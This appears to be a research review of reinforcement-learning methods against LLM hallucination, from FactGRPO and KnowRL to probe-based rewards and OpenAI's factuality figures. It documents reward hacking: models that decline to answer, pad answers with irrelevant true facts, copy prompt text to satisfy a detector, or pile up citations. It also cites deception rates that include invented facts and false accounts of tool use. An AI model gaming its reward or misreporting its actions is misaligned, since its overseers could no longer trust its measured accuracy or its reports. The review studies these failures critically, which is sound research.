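Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setting, as far as the released code and data allowed. They could not fully reproduce any method's reported results. The rebuilt FLAME, for instance, beat ordinary training by 2.6 points on biographies, compared with the 5.6 points its developers had reported. It also won only 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons against ordinary training, whereas its developers had reported a 51.2% win rate and no loss of helpfulness. Amatya and colleagues had to substitute some unreleased components and use a newer judge, so the original claim may still be right for the original system.

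KnowRL's published gain was reproduced, but it is misleading because its developers measure SimpleQA accuracy only over the questions the model attempts. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Amatya and colleagues report for 500 questions.

| | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 51 | 465 |
| Correct | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Correct, as a share of attempts | 2.0% | 5.7% |

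The model's accuracy on the questions it attempted nearly tripled, but its number of correct answers fell from nine to two. At its old accuracy of 2%, it would still have had about a one in six chance of getting two or more of the 35 attempted questions right, so the increase is not enough to conclude that the model has become better at recognizing what it knows.

Yet the model gives 407 fewer wrong answers, which is a large and real reduction in hallucinations by the definition used here. Hallucinations fell because the model stopped answering, though that is a poor reason for its score to rise. The reward encourages the model to decline. Leaving out the smaller terms, an attempt with probability p of being correct earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, which exceeds the 1 point for declining only if p is above two thirds. In several of the runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model learned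 to decline 97% to 100% of questions. This did not happen when they used the settings in the published paper, which include a preliminary stage of supervised training.

### One base model for all five

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested all the versions in the same way. They used VeriScore to score long answers, which were biographies and responses to factual instructions from a set called Alpaca-Fact. They also ran VeriScore with a language model that filters out claims irrelevant to the question. The last column of the table comes from the published rates of correct answers and abstentions on short questions.

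| Model | Claims per biography | Precision on biographies | Precision after filtering | Wrong answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 154 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 117 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 155 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 146 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 534 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 951 |

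No method significantly outperformed the untrained model overall, and only two improvements on long answers were statistically significant. The first was in FAITH's precision on filtered biographies, but FAITH had been trained on short quiz answers, and its "biographies" averaged about three words and less than one claim. The second was in FactGRPO's combined score for precision and recall on filtered biographies, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342. This gain is significant when K, the target number of claims in the recall formula, is 20, but not when it is 23.

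The effect in the SimpleQA column is larger than either of these. The untrained model declined to answer 81% of the questions, while FactGRPO declined only 41%. FactGRPO answered 18 more questions correctly and 380 more incorrectly. The supervised stage alone, which uses the data Chen and colleagues released, had already caused this change. Their evaluation could not have revealed it because all six of their benchmarks call for long answers.

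FLAME gave 37 fewer wrong answers than the untrained model and only two fewer correct ones. Plain accuracy does not reflect this improvement, since it went from 3.4% to 3.2%.

### True claims about something else

The filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for every model that wrote at length. Amatya and colleagues found answers similar to the one about Leon Wildes. FactGRPO wrote about what garden designers do when asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, and it described the Shaolin Temple in China when asked about a humorist called Shaolin.

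The Suarez answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. An average biography from the untrained model, with 12 supported claims out of about 28, would score 0.42, or at most 0.52 with the relevance bonus. The bonus can determine which of two answers to the same question scores higher only when their precision terms are within 0.1 of each other.

These examples come from a first run that left out the relevance term, but a second run with the full reward behaved almost identically. In both runs, the reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking.

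It is less clear that training made the problem worse. The untrained model also wrote irrelevant claims, and filtering them out lowered its score on biographies by 6.8 points, compared with 4.1 for FactGRPO. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO lost more, 15.3 points compared with 12.7 for the untrained model. The reward clearly fails to discourage irrelevant facts, but the evidence that it increased them comes mainly from the falling win rates that Chen and colleagues measured.

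### When the evaluation matters more than the training

Small changes to the evaluation changed the scores more than any method improved them. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Switching to a different judge changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA. FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact was 10% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78% when they were left out. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time.

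Switching the evidence source from web search to Wikipedia also changed the order of the models. FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web search and significantly above it with Wikipedia. Anyone who reports a gain of one or two points therefore needs to show that it holds with a different evidence source.

Amatya and colleagues also had two of the authors label 300 claims by hand, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so about a third of the rejections were false alarms.

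These error rates allow a rough check on the result of Chen and colleagues. If the same rates applied there, 14.4 of the original model's 22.1 rejected claims per answer were unsupported, along with 0.7 of its 23.5 accepted claims, for a total of 15.1. The main trained model had 10.8 rejected claims per answer. Even if all of these were unsupported, its total would reach 15.1 only if the unsupported share of its accepted claims rose from 3% to about 15%. Training against a checker could conceivably cause such a rise, but a real reduction in unsupported claims is more likely, although its size is uncertain.

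### What the failed reproductions can establish

The rerun of FactGRPO used 400 training steps instead of about 3,700 and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, compared with the gains of 21.2 and 19.5 that Chen and colleagues had reported. Amatya and colleagues say that the rerun tests a tenth of the training, not the full method.

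The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps of the rerun to 0.718 in the last 80, too little to test whether a higher score means fewer hallucinations. FLAME has the same problem, because its answers scored lower on its own reward than the untrained model's did. FactAlign is a better test because training raised its reward slightly, but its precision on the common benchmark did not improve.

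The shorter training also does not explain one discrepancy. In the original experiment, the supervised stage alone raised precision on Alpaca-Fact from 60.2% to 70.1%. Amatya and colleagues used the same released data for this stage, but precision fell slightly, from 61.8% to 61.6%. Differences in how they fine-tuned the model or generated its answers may be responsible.

*Only Say What You Know*, by a different group, used the VeriScore reward as a baseline for four models and scored the results with VeriScore running on GPT-5. The combined score for precision and recall rose by 6.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Chen and colleagues had used, and by 1.7 for Qwen3-14B. It fell slightly for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. A yes-or-no reward based on retrieved documents, from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), gave a similar pattern, with a gain of 6.6 points for Llama and changes between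 −0.9 and +1.0 for the Qwen models. Chen and colleagues' result therefore has some outside support, but only for one model and with the same kind of checker.

### Fewer sentences, fewer errors

The simplest way for a model to make fewer false claims is to make fewer claims overall. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its model tended to shorten long answers during training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured this effect by training the same models with different rewards.

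Their score is the share of answers with no unsupported sentences. It rises when answers get shorter, even if the error rate per sentence stays the same. Let a be the share of error-free answers when answers have n factual sentences. If errors are independent, the expected share for answers with m factual sentences is a^(m/n). The last column of the table below applies this formula to their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

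| Reward | Answers without an unsupported sentence | Factual sentences per answer | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.6% | 19.4 | – |
| Support only | 51.2% | 8.6 | 50% |
| Support, detail and preference | 49.6% | 8.9 | 48% |
| Support and a checklist | 49.9% | 17.3 | 24% |

The first reward more than doubled the share of error-free answers, and shorter answers are enough to explain nearly all of that increase. The second reward, adapted from Chen and colleagues, had almost the same effect here. On another model, Qwen3-4B, the adapted reward raised the share from 21.4% to 30.8% while the answers got longer, so shorter answers don't explain that increase.

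The third reward adds a checklist, written by two other language models, of the points a good answer to each question should cover. After training, the model's answers were almost as long as before, yet about half were free of errors, twice what the formula predicts. They covered 45.7% of the checklist, up from 36.4% before training, while the reward for support alone cut coverage to 16.3%. The formula is rough because the figures are averages over several benchmarks, but the contrast is too large for that to explain.

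Shorter answers spare the reader some false statements, but whether they are an improvement depends on what they leave out. *Only Say What You Know* proposes a method that made Qwen3-14B's answers 61% shorter and raised its combined VeriScore by 5.6 points, so by VeriScore's measure, the model must have cut mostly repetition and unsupported claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* checks for losses in other skills, using four hallucination tests alongside ten tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions.

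### A reward that ignores the answer

All these rewards contain at least some information about truth. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) instead trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal terms and words, regardless of whether the answer was right.

The reward climbed steadily from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Citations became about ten times as common, and the average response grew from 107 words to 193.

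Most of the accuracy loss came from missing answers. The instructions asked the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses that did so fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (word-pieces), but the reward kept rising with length beyond that limit. By the end of training, most responses reached the limit and probably broke off before the final line. Sahoo and Shenk also prove that never committing to an answer is the best strategy under such a reward, but they note that their experiment cannot show whether the model learned this strategy or was simply cut off. A test with a higher limit would distinguish between the two. They also trained the model only once.

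As with KnowRL, counting false answers leads to a different conclusion than measuring accuracy. Going by the percentages, the model gave 128 wrong answers before training and 12 afterwards. It still answered 35 questions, 23 of them correctly, which is too few to tell whether its legal reasoning had changed. The citations are a separate problem. One case name, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times across a small set of responses. Every case name the researchers extracted passed an automatic check of its form, but that check doesn't establish whether the case exists.

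Sahoo and Shenk had designed a warning score to detect this sort of failure, but it depended almost entirely on length and soon reached its maximum. Their experiment is an extreme case, since nobody would propose word count as a measure of truth. It is still relevant to real detectors because some of them depend heavily on answer length, as the comparisons with human labels showed.

### Reductions that a separate check confirmed

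Amatya and colleagues did confirm one reduction. Their own attempt to retrain FactAlign failed, but they also used 190 questions to test the model that its developers had released. Compared with the model it started from, it made 19% fewer unsupported claims per answer and 6% more supported ones, with almost the same total number of claims. The improvement persisted when they replaced web search with a collection of Wikipedia passages. The researchers were independent of FactAlign's developers, but they ran this test with SAFE, the same checker that FactAlign's training relied on.

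Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, further separated the checker used for training from the one used for evaluation. Their reward uses no search during training. One part is a checklist of facts that the original model had stated in earlier samples and that Wikipedia confirmed. The other is a small model that scores the truth of each claim from its wording alone. They used FActScore and VeriScore, which do look up evidence, for the final evaluation.

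Training Qwen2.5-14B on the truth score alone raised its FActScore from 46.8% to 69.6%. On another benchmark, which asks for long answers on topics from Wikipedia, precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4% but recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. On a third, a judge preferred the trained model's answers only 15.3% of the time. When training also included the checklist, FActScore reached 61.2%, and on the Wikipedia topics precision rose to 55.2% and recall rose slightly, to 68.1%. This second model gained less on FActScore, but it made fewer errors than the original model without leaving more out. These results are good evidence that the gains carry over to checkers that weren't used in training. Those checkers aren't fully independent of the training, though, because the small model had learned from claims labelled by a Wikipedia-based checker.

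The clearest confirmation that includes human judgement comes from a narrow task. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese technology company Tencent that answers questions about a user's past behaviour on Tencent's platforms. The system stores each item in the user's history in compressed form, and the model sometimes invents details when it reads an item back. During training, a reward model compared each answer with the original text. It deducted points for fabrications, omissions, wrong dates and faulty reasoning, and added points for completeness.

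GPT-5.5, a stronger model than the one that gave the rewards, then graded answers to 1,000 questions. The share of answers with a fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and the fully correct share rose from 56.0% to 90.0%. Omissions increased slightly, but completeness stayed close to 91.5%, so the model had not simply stopped answering. Human raters and a second judge model found the same trend. Agreement between the judge and humans (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.72 to 0.91.

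This task was easier than writing biographies because the judge had the full source text and did not have to search for evidence, and because the reward penalized omissions as well as inventions. The drop of 29 points was also large compared with any plausible grading error. The result concerns only faithfulness to the stored text, since the model would still repeat a mistake in it. Tencent cannot release the user data for privacy reasons, so outside researchers cannot repeat the test on the same questions.

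## Experiments that use a hallucination probe as the reward

Fact-checking every answer with web search is expensive when training requires millions of scores. A probe costs far less because it only reads activations that a model computes anyway. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes as the reward for training Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. In *Features as Rewards*, they report that the model hallucinated 58% less. They estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps cost $3,818 with probes and would have cost $344,064 with Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search.

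### From a flagged claim to a reward

Training the probes required labelled examples. Gemma answered about 21,000 prompts from LongFact++, a prompt set used in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). Each prompt asked for as many names, dates and numbers as possible. Gemini extracted about 5 million claims from the answers and checked each one twice with web search. It labelled 65.5% of the claims as supported and 22.9% as not supported. For the remaining 11.6%, it could not verify the claim or its two checks disagreed.

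Training then repeated five steps:

1. A probe reads Gemma's activations and marks where each claim begins and ends.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination, and flags it if the estimate is at least 0.7.
3. In a separate prompt, Gemma chooses whether to keep, retract or correct the flagged claim, and writes a short passage to add to the answer.
4. One of two further probes scores the passage, depending on whether it is a correction or a retraction. These probes learned to predict Gemini's grades, and they read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma.
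5. Reinforcement learning makes passages with high scores more likely.

If Gemma had written that Mary Anning studied at Oxford, a good retraction would withdraw the claim and advise the reader to check it, while a good correction would replace it with something true, such as that she had little formal education. The frozen copy keeps its original weights, so training can raise a passage's score only by changing the text.

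Before training, Gemini graded only 14.7% of Gemma's attempted corrections as successful, compared with 69.4% of its retractions. Because corrections were harder, Prasad and colleagues capped the reward for a retraction at about two thirds of the reward for a correction. They also used the frozen copy as a judge, which penalized unreadable passages and gave vague ones no reward. Keeping a claim earned no reward, even if it was true.

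### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 new prompts and again used Gemini to extract and check the claims. The last row of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Stage | Claims per answer | Hallucinations per answer | Share of the original hallucinations removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.6 | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model without corrections | 63.4 | 15.8 | 10% |
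| Corrections and retractions placed in the answer | 59.1 | 9.6 | 35% |
| Hallucinations that these passages resolve, less true claims they withdraw | 59.1 | 7.4 | 13% |

The 10% comes from a change in the model's default behaviour, which remains when the probes are switched off. The other 48 points require the probes at test time, to identify where Gemma should review what it has written. Without them, the trained model would still produce almost 16 hallucinations in an answer of about 63 claims.

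Even the change in default behaviour is somewhat surprising, because Gemma received rewards only for passages about flagged claims, not for making fewer false claims in the first place.

The 35% comes from text that Gemma writes after a correction. The system inserts the correction directly after the flagged claim, and Gemma continues from there. An early correction can prevent later claims that would have built on the error. Prasad and colleagues also suggest that corrections in the text make the model more cautious, but they don't yet know how this works.

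The 13% is a net figure. The probes catch about 5.4 of the 9.6 hallucinations still in an average answer. Gemma corrects 22% of those and properly retracts 36%, which resolves about 3.1. But the probes also flag about 0.9 claims per answer that are not hallucinations, and the trained model almost never keeps them. Subtracting these leaves 2.2, or 13% of the original 17.5.

A false claim also stays in the answer after the model corrects or retracts it. The reader sees the claim, then a phrase such as "actually, let me check that", then the correction or retraction. A metric can reasonably stop counting a withdrawn claim as a hallucination, since the answer no longer presents it as true, but the reader still has to read about six of these interruptions per answer, some of them wrong.

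In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction disrupts the rest of the text. For example, when asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model began to explain it, then wrote that it knew of no such case. It then alternated between describing the case and retracting the description.

Comparing the full system with simpler versions shows how much the training contributed. The fine-tuned model in the table learned to imitate Gemma's earlier corrections and retractions, without reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues added this full comparison after readers asked for it, and ran it only once.

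| System | Total reduction | Default behaviour | Later text | Corrections themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with probes | about 31% | 0 | about 25 | about 6 |
| Fine-tuned model with probes | 39% | about −1 | 33 | 8 |
| Trained with probe rewards, with probes | 58% | 10 | 35 | 13 |
| The same, with corrections kept out of the answer | 31% | 10 | 0 | about 21 |

More than half of the 58% is therefore available without any training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own summary of the work, acknowledges that much of the gain in later text comes from putting corrections into the answer. The fine-tuned model improves nearly as much in later text as the model trained with probe rewards. The main advantages of reinforcement learning are that it changes the model's default behaviour and produces better corrections.

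The main result also uses best-of-32 sampling. Gemma writes 32 passages for each flagged claim. A majority vote decides whether to keep, correct or retract the claim, and the probes select the best passage of the winning type. With about six flags per answer, each answer requires roughly 200 passages. Without best-of-32 sampling, the reduction is only slightly smaller.

### An AUROC of 0.94 and a recall of 0.56

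In validation, the probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 0.94. In the complete system, it had a precision (the share of flagged claims that are hallucinations) of 0.85 and a recall (or sensitivity) of 0.56. AUROC measures something different from precision and recall, so the lower figures don't by themselves show that the probe got worse.

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, whereas precision and recall depend on the threshold chosen. The researchers used 0.7 and did not tune it for the test. Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are.

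The probe's inputs also differed between validation and the complete system. In validation, the probe received claims that Gemini had already marked out and the original model's activations. In the complete system, another probe marks out the claims as the model writes, and the activations come from the trained model. Either change could make classification harder.

A rough calculation suggests that the threshold explains most of the apparent gap. An average answer contains about 49.5 claims that are not hallucinations, and the probe wrongly flags 0.9 of them, a false-positive rate of 1.8%. If the probe's scores for hallucinations and for other claims both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.94 means the two averages are 2.2 standard deviations apart. A threshold with a 1.8% false-positive rate would then catch 54% of hallucinations, close to the observed 56%.

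The same calculation also predicts the measured recall when corrections stay out of the answer. Precision is then 0.88 and recall 0.61, which implies a false-positive rate of about 2.8%, and the predicted recall is also 0.61. The probe may well have lost some accuracy between validation and testing, but these figures can be explained without such a loss.

At a more lenient threshold, the same probe would look much more sensitive. With a false-positive rate of 10%, it should catch about 82% of hallucinations. Obeso and colleagues report recall at exactly that rate, which makes their detectors easier to compare. Their probes look for invented details such as names, dates and citations. On LongFact++ answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the results were:

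| Detector | AUROC | Recall at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 29% |
| Linear probe | 0.89 | 70% |
| Probe trained with small added weights in the model | 0.93 | 78% |

These results make it more plausible that activations contain useful information about hallucinations. But a 10% false-positive rate would be a poor choice for a system that withdraws nearly everything it flags, because it would flag about five claims in an answer with 50 true ones.

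Even the stricter threshold might not suit a more accurate model. Hallucinations made up 27.5% of the original Gemma's claims, but suppose a better model makes 1,000 claims, of which only 50 are false. With the same error rates, the probe would catch 28 hallucinations and flag 17 true claims. If the model again resolves 58% of the hallucinations it reconsiders, it would remove about 16 false claims and withdraw 17 true ones. The corrections themselves would then do no net good, although later text might still improve. A higher threshold would help, but the probe would also catch fewer hallucinations.

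### Signs that the drop is real

The model did not get this result mainly by making fewer claims. Without corrections, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with the original's 63.6. With corrections in the text, the number fell to 59.1, but hallucinations fell much more. The number of claims that were not hallucinations rose from 46.1 per answer in the original model to 49.5.

However, those other claims include some that Gemini could not verify. The paper's main results give the number of hallucinations and the total number of claims, but don't separate supported claims from unverifiable ones. In the data used to train the probes, an average answer had 7.5 unverifiable claims. If the trained model averaged 9.2, because it replaced some invented claims that Gemini could refute with vaguer ones that Gemini couldn't, that alone would explain the 10% change in default behaviour.

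Scores on standard mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks mostly rose or fell by a point or less. The exception was MMLU, a broad exam of factual and academic knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a two-point drop on the full test is unlikely to be chance. The loss is small, but it is in the kind of knowledge that helps a model avoid hallucinations.

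The benchmarks may also miss some loss of ability, because they may greatly understate what the model can do. The original Gemma scored 23.3% in this test on MATH, a set of competition problems, although Google had reported 83.8%. Prasad and colleagues suggest that such differences may come from the prompts and the way the software extracts answers.

In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer on 508 of 999 prompts, which suggests that training did not damage the writing. But the comparison left out corrections, so it does not show whether readers would accept the version with corrections, which accounts for most of the 58% reduction.

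Prasad and colleagues also checked more than 500 examples by hand, covering both the labels on claims and the grades for corrections. An audit of that size could estimate the error rate fairly precisely. If people agreed with Gemini on 90% of 500 randomly chosen labels, for instance, the margin of error would be less than three percentage points. But the paper gives no agreement or error rate, so readers can't tell how many labels were wrong.

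### One grader for training and testing

The main weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Pro both produced the probes' training labels and judged whether hallucinations had fallen, using the same prompts and search tools for both. The labels marked which claims are hallucinations and which corrections are good. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and write that most labels are consistent "by construction".

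Any systematic error in Gemini's labels can therefore carry over into the probes and the training, and can then be scored as a success in the final test.

One of the four successful corrections the researchers chose to display illustrates the risk. Gemma had written that the later aircraft of the aviation pioneer Alberto Santos-Dumont, such as the *Demoiselle*, were box-kite designs. It then corrected this to say that his aircraft were not box-kite designs and that he mainly built monoplanes. Gemini graded the error as fixed. The correction was right about the *Demoiselle*, which was a monoplane. But read literally, it also added an error, because Santos-Dumont built many airships too, and the 14-bis, which he flew in 1906, had box-kite wings.

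Gemini could also be too generous to corrections that replace an invented detail with something vague. In one of the randomly selected examples, Gemma had cited a highway crash on a specific date as a cause of severe blood loss. It replaced the crash with general causes such as internal bleeding, and Gemini counted this as a full correction. That may be fair, but a reward based on such grades teaches a model that it can safely replace details with general statements.

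If the probes and the final test miss the same kinds of hallucinations, the measured reduction will be larger than the real one. Suppose Gemini consistently misses one hallucination in five. The original model would then produce about 21.9 per answer, of which Gemini detects 17.5. If the system removes 58% of those 17.5 and none of the others, the real reduction is 46%.

Of the three parts of the 58%, the 13% from the corrections themselves is the most exposed to this problem, because the reward probes learned to predict the grades that determine it. The 35% from later text is less exposed, because the untrained model already achieved about 25 points of this kind without ever receiving a reward based on Gemini's grades. The 10% change in default behaviour did not come from a direct reward either, but a modest change in Gemini's errors could produce a change that small. If Gemini stopped wrongly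 rejecting 3.6% of the true claims, the model's measured hallucination rate would fall from 27.5% to about 24.9%, matching the observed drop, without any improvement in the model.

Two other results make it less likely that the whole reduction is an artefact. Fine-tuning on examples graded by Gemini did not lower the number of hallucinations Gemini found in the model's ordinary answers, so learning from its grades does not automatically improve the test result. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used Gemma's own written judgements as the reward, the trained model hallucinated more, so the evaluation can show when training fails.

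A blind human check would settle much of this. Annotators would take random answers from the original model, the trained model and the full system, then find and label the claims without seeing Gemini's verdicts. They would need to include claims that Gemini had accepted or called unverifiable, because checking only the claims it rejected would not reveal the errors it missed. They would also have to check each correction for new errors. A different judge model would be cheaper than human annotators but might make the same mistakes as Gemini.

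The same problem arises with simpler detectors. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) describes an insurance model whose developers used Vectara's detector, HHEM, both in the reward and as their main measure of hallucination. The first version learned to copy text from the prompt word for word. HHEM checks whether the source supports the output, so copying is an easy way to score well. The developers added penalties for the unwanted behaviours they noticed, and the final model had a measured hallucination rate of 0.6%. Because HHEM was also used in training, this result is weaker evidence that the model rarely hallucinates than a similar score from a detector not used in training would be.

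### Other experiments with internal rewards

Training a model against a detector may teach it to evade the detector. Prasad and colleagues argue that running the probes on a frozen copy of the model prevented this in their experiment, but they accept that further training might change the result. In one run, the reward probes selected equally good corrections whether they read the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's.

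Other experiments have been less successful. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) studied small language models on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A simple probe could identify correct solutions almost perfectly, but the model's performance collapsed when they included the probe in the reward. The probe's high AUROC on existing answers was not enough to make it a good reward. A program can check every Countdown solution exactly, so this result does not depend on a fallible grader, although the task is much narrower than writing factual answers.

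*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a similar failure in a simulated robot. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activations into simpler features, to find features associated with successful actions. They could easily select actions that scored much higher on these features, but the robot did not complete more tasks.

Both experiments measured success independently of the internal signal and its training labels. For hallucinations, people would have to provide that measure. No other group appears to have published a replication of the Gemma experiment, but Prasad and colleagues have released full answers with Gemini's grades, so outside researchers could start having people check the answers without repeating the training. They would need about 200 independently sampled claims each from the original model's answers and from those with corrections in the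 text to confirm the drop in false claims between the two. Confirming the 10% change in default behaviour would take about 4,500.

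## Evidence from systems in use

Researchers chose the prompts in nearly all the tests described so far. Users ask their own questions, through products that may combine the model with a search tool, hidden instructions and safeguards. A developer can get closer to these conditions by testing models on prompts from real conversations, as OpenAI has done since GPT-5.

### ChatGPT prompts and public benchmarks

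OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) tested old and new models on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, using a grading model with web access to look for errors. The first three columns of figures come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, and the last is calculated from them.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response |
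|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main, its successor | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking, its successor | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

Neither new model improved mainly by writing less. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made about 70% fewer incorrect claims per response but only 6% fewer correct ones.

The grader is the weak point, because people who independently judged claims it had extracted agreed with it on only 75% of them. If that figure applied to each model's claims, only a measured fall of more than 50 points would guarantee a real one, but the fall from o3 to gpt-5-thinking was 8 points. OpenAI trusted the grader anyway, because a manual check of the disagreements suggested that it tended to catch real errors that people had missed. This is plausible, but checking disagreements cannot reveal errors that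 both the grader and the people missed, or claims that the grader never extracted.

The 75% may also understate how well the grader does on ordinary claims, because the sample that people checked probably contained an unusually large share of claims the grader had rejected. If the sample had been random and the grader had rejected 13% of it, those rejections could explain at most 13 of the 25 points of disagreement, even if people had accepted every one of those claims. The other 12 points would have to come from claims that the grader accepted and people rejected, which is the opposite of the pattern OpenAI describes.

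gpt-5-thinking also did better than o3 on public benchmarks, but by very different amounts. Its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA, without web access, was 40%, compared with 46% for o3, a reduction of 13%. The reduction in incorrect claims was 65% on the ChatGPT prompts, and it made less than a fifth as many errors on prompts from LongFact and FActScore. For gpt-5-main, the reduction was 10% on SimpleQA and 26% on the ChatGPT prompts. The benchmarks therefore predicted the direction of both changes correctly, but two model updates are far too few to show how large a gain on SimpleQA must be for users to notice it.

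### A 30% reduction with search switched on

Four months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. The share of ChatGPT answers containing an error fell from 8.8% to 6.1% with search, but only from 12.7% to 12.0% without it, a reduction of about 6%. The 30% figure also applies only to the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, describes GPT-5.2 as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors on prompts of this kind.

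The choice of GPT-5.1 for comparison also affects how large the improvement looks. According to Aigazine, a news site that summarized the system card's charts, 7.3% of GPT-5's responses contained a major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 therefore had a higher error rate than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2's rate was about a fifth lower than GPT-5's.

These figures don't match the ones from August. The August card gave GPT-5's thinking model an error rate of 4.5% for claims and 4.8% for responses, while the December figures are 1.1% and 7.3%. The claim rate fell by three quarters and the response rate rose by half, for what is nominally the same model. OpenAI sometimes compares against a later version of an old model, but since the rates moved in opposite directions, a change in the prompts, the grader or the way responses are split into claims is a more likely explanation.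 Multiplying the August and December reductions together therefore wouldn't give a valid total.

The kind of prompt makes an even larger difference. GPT-5.2 with browsing had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas that OpenAI examined, including legal and regulatory questions. Its rate with web search was 35.6% on HalluHard's legal questions.

### Conversations that users had flagged

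For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported results on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response.

A modest increase in length is enough to produce this gap. If one claim in ten is wrong and a response contains ten claims, 65% of responses have an error. Reducing the claim error rate by 23% while writing 25% more claims only lowers that share to 63%. A reader who needs an error-free response gains very little, while one who wants a lot of mostly accurate detail gains more.

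Tests built from flagged conversations also favour the newer model. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, expects a small advantage because these tests consist of cases where older models failed. Suppose two models each always get 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, including 60 that both get wrong. They are equally accurate, but on a test made up of the 100 questions the old model gets wrong, the old model fails every time and the new one fails 60% of the time. The real advantage is smaller, since a model does not repeat every mistake when asked again.

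In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5 on conversations where users had reported an error, but was significantly less likely to repeat the reported error. The way the test selects questions would produce that pattern, but so would real progress on the errors that bother users most. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the next model did better on both measures, with substantially fewer errors overall. OpenAI warns there to expect much higher absolute error rates on this test than in normal use.

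However, flagged conversations don't always show the largest improvement. In *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, Peters reports a 52.5% reduction in hallucinated claims on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance, but a 37.3% reduction on flagged conversations.

### Live traffic and replayed traffic

The GPT-5 system card compares results from a fixed test with results from live traffic for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, but not for factual errors. On a fixed set of prompts, gpt-5-main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. OpenAI also ran early A/B tests, which randomly gave users either the old model or the new one so that both faced the same mix of questions. In these tests, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, so the fixed test had predicted the change well.

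The nearest equivalent came with GPT-5.2, when OpenAI measured deception in live traffic. Its definition of deception overlaps with hallucination because it includes invented facts and citations, as well as false accounts of what the model did, such as which tools it ran.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
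| Question about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Question about a missing image, flexible format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

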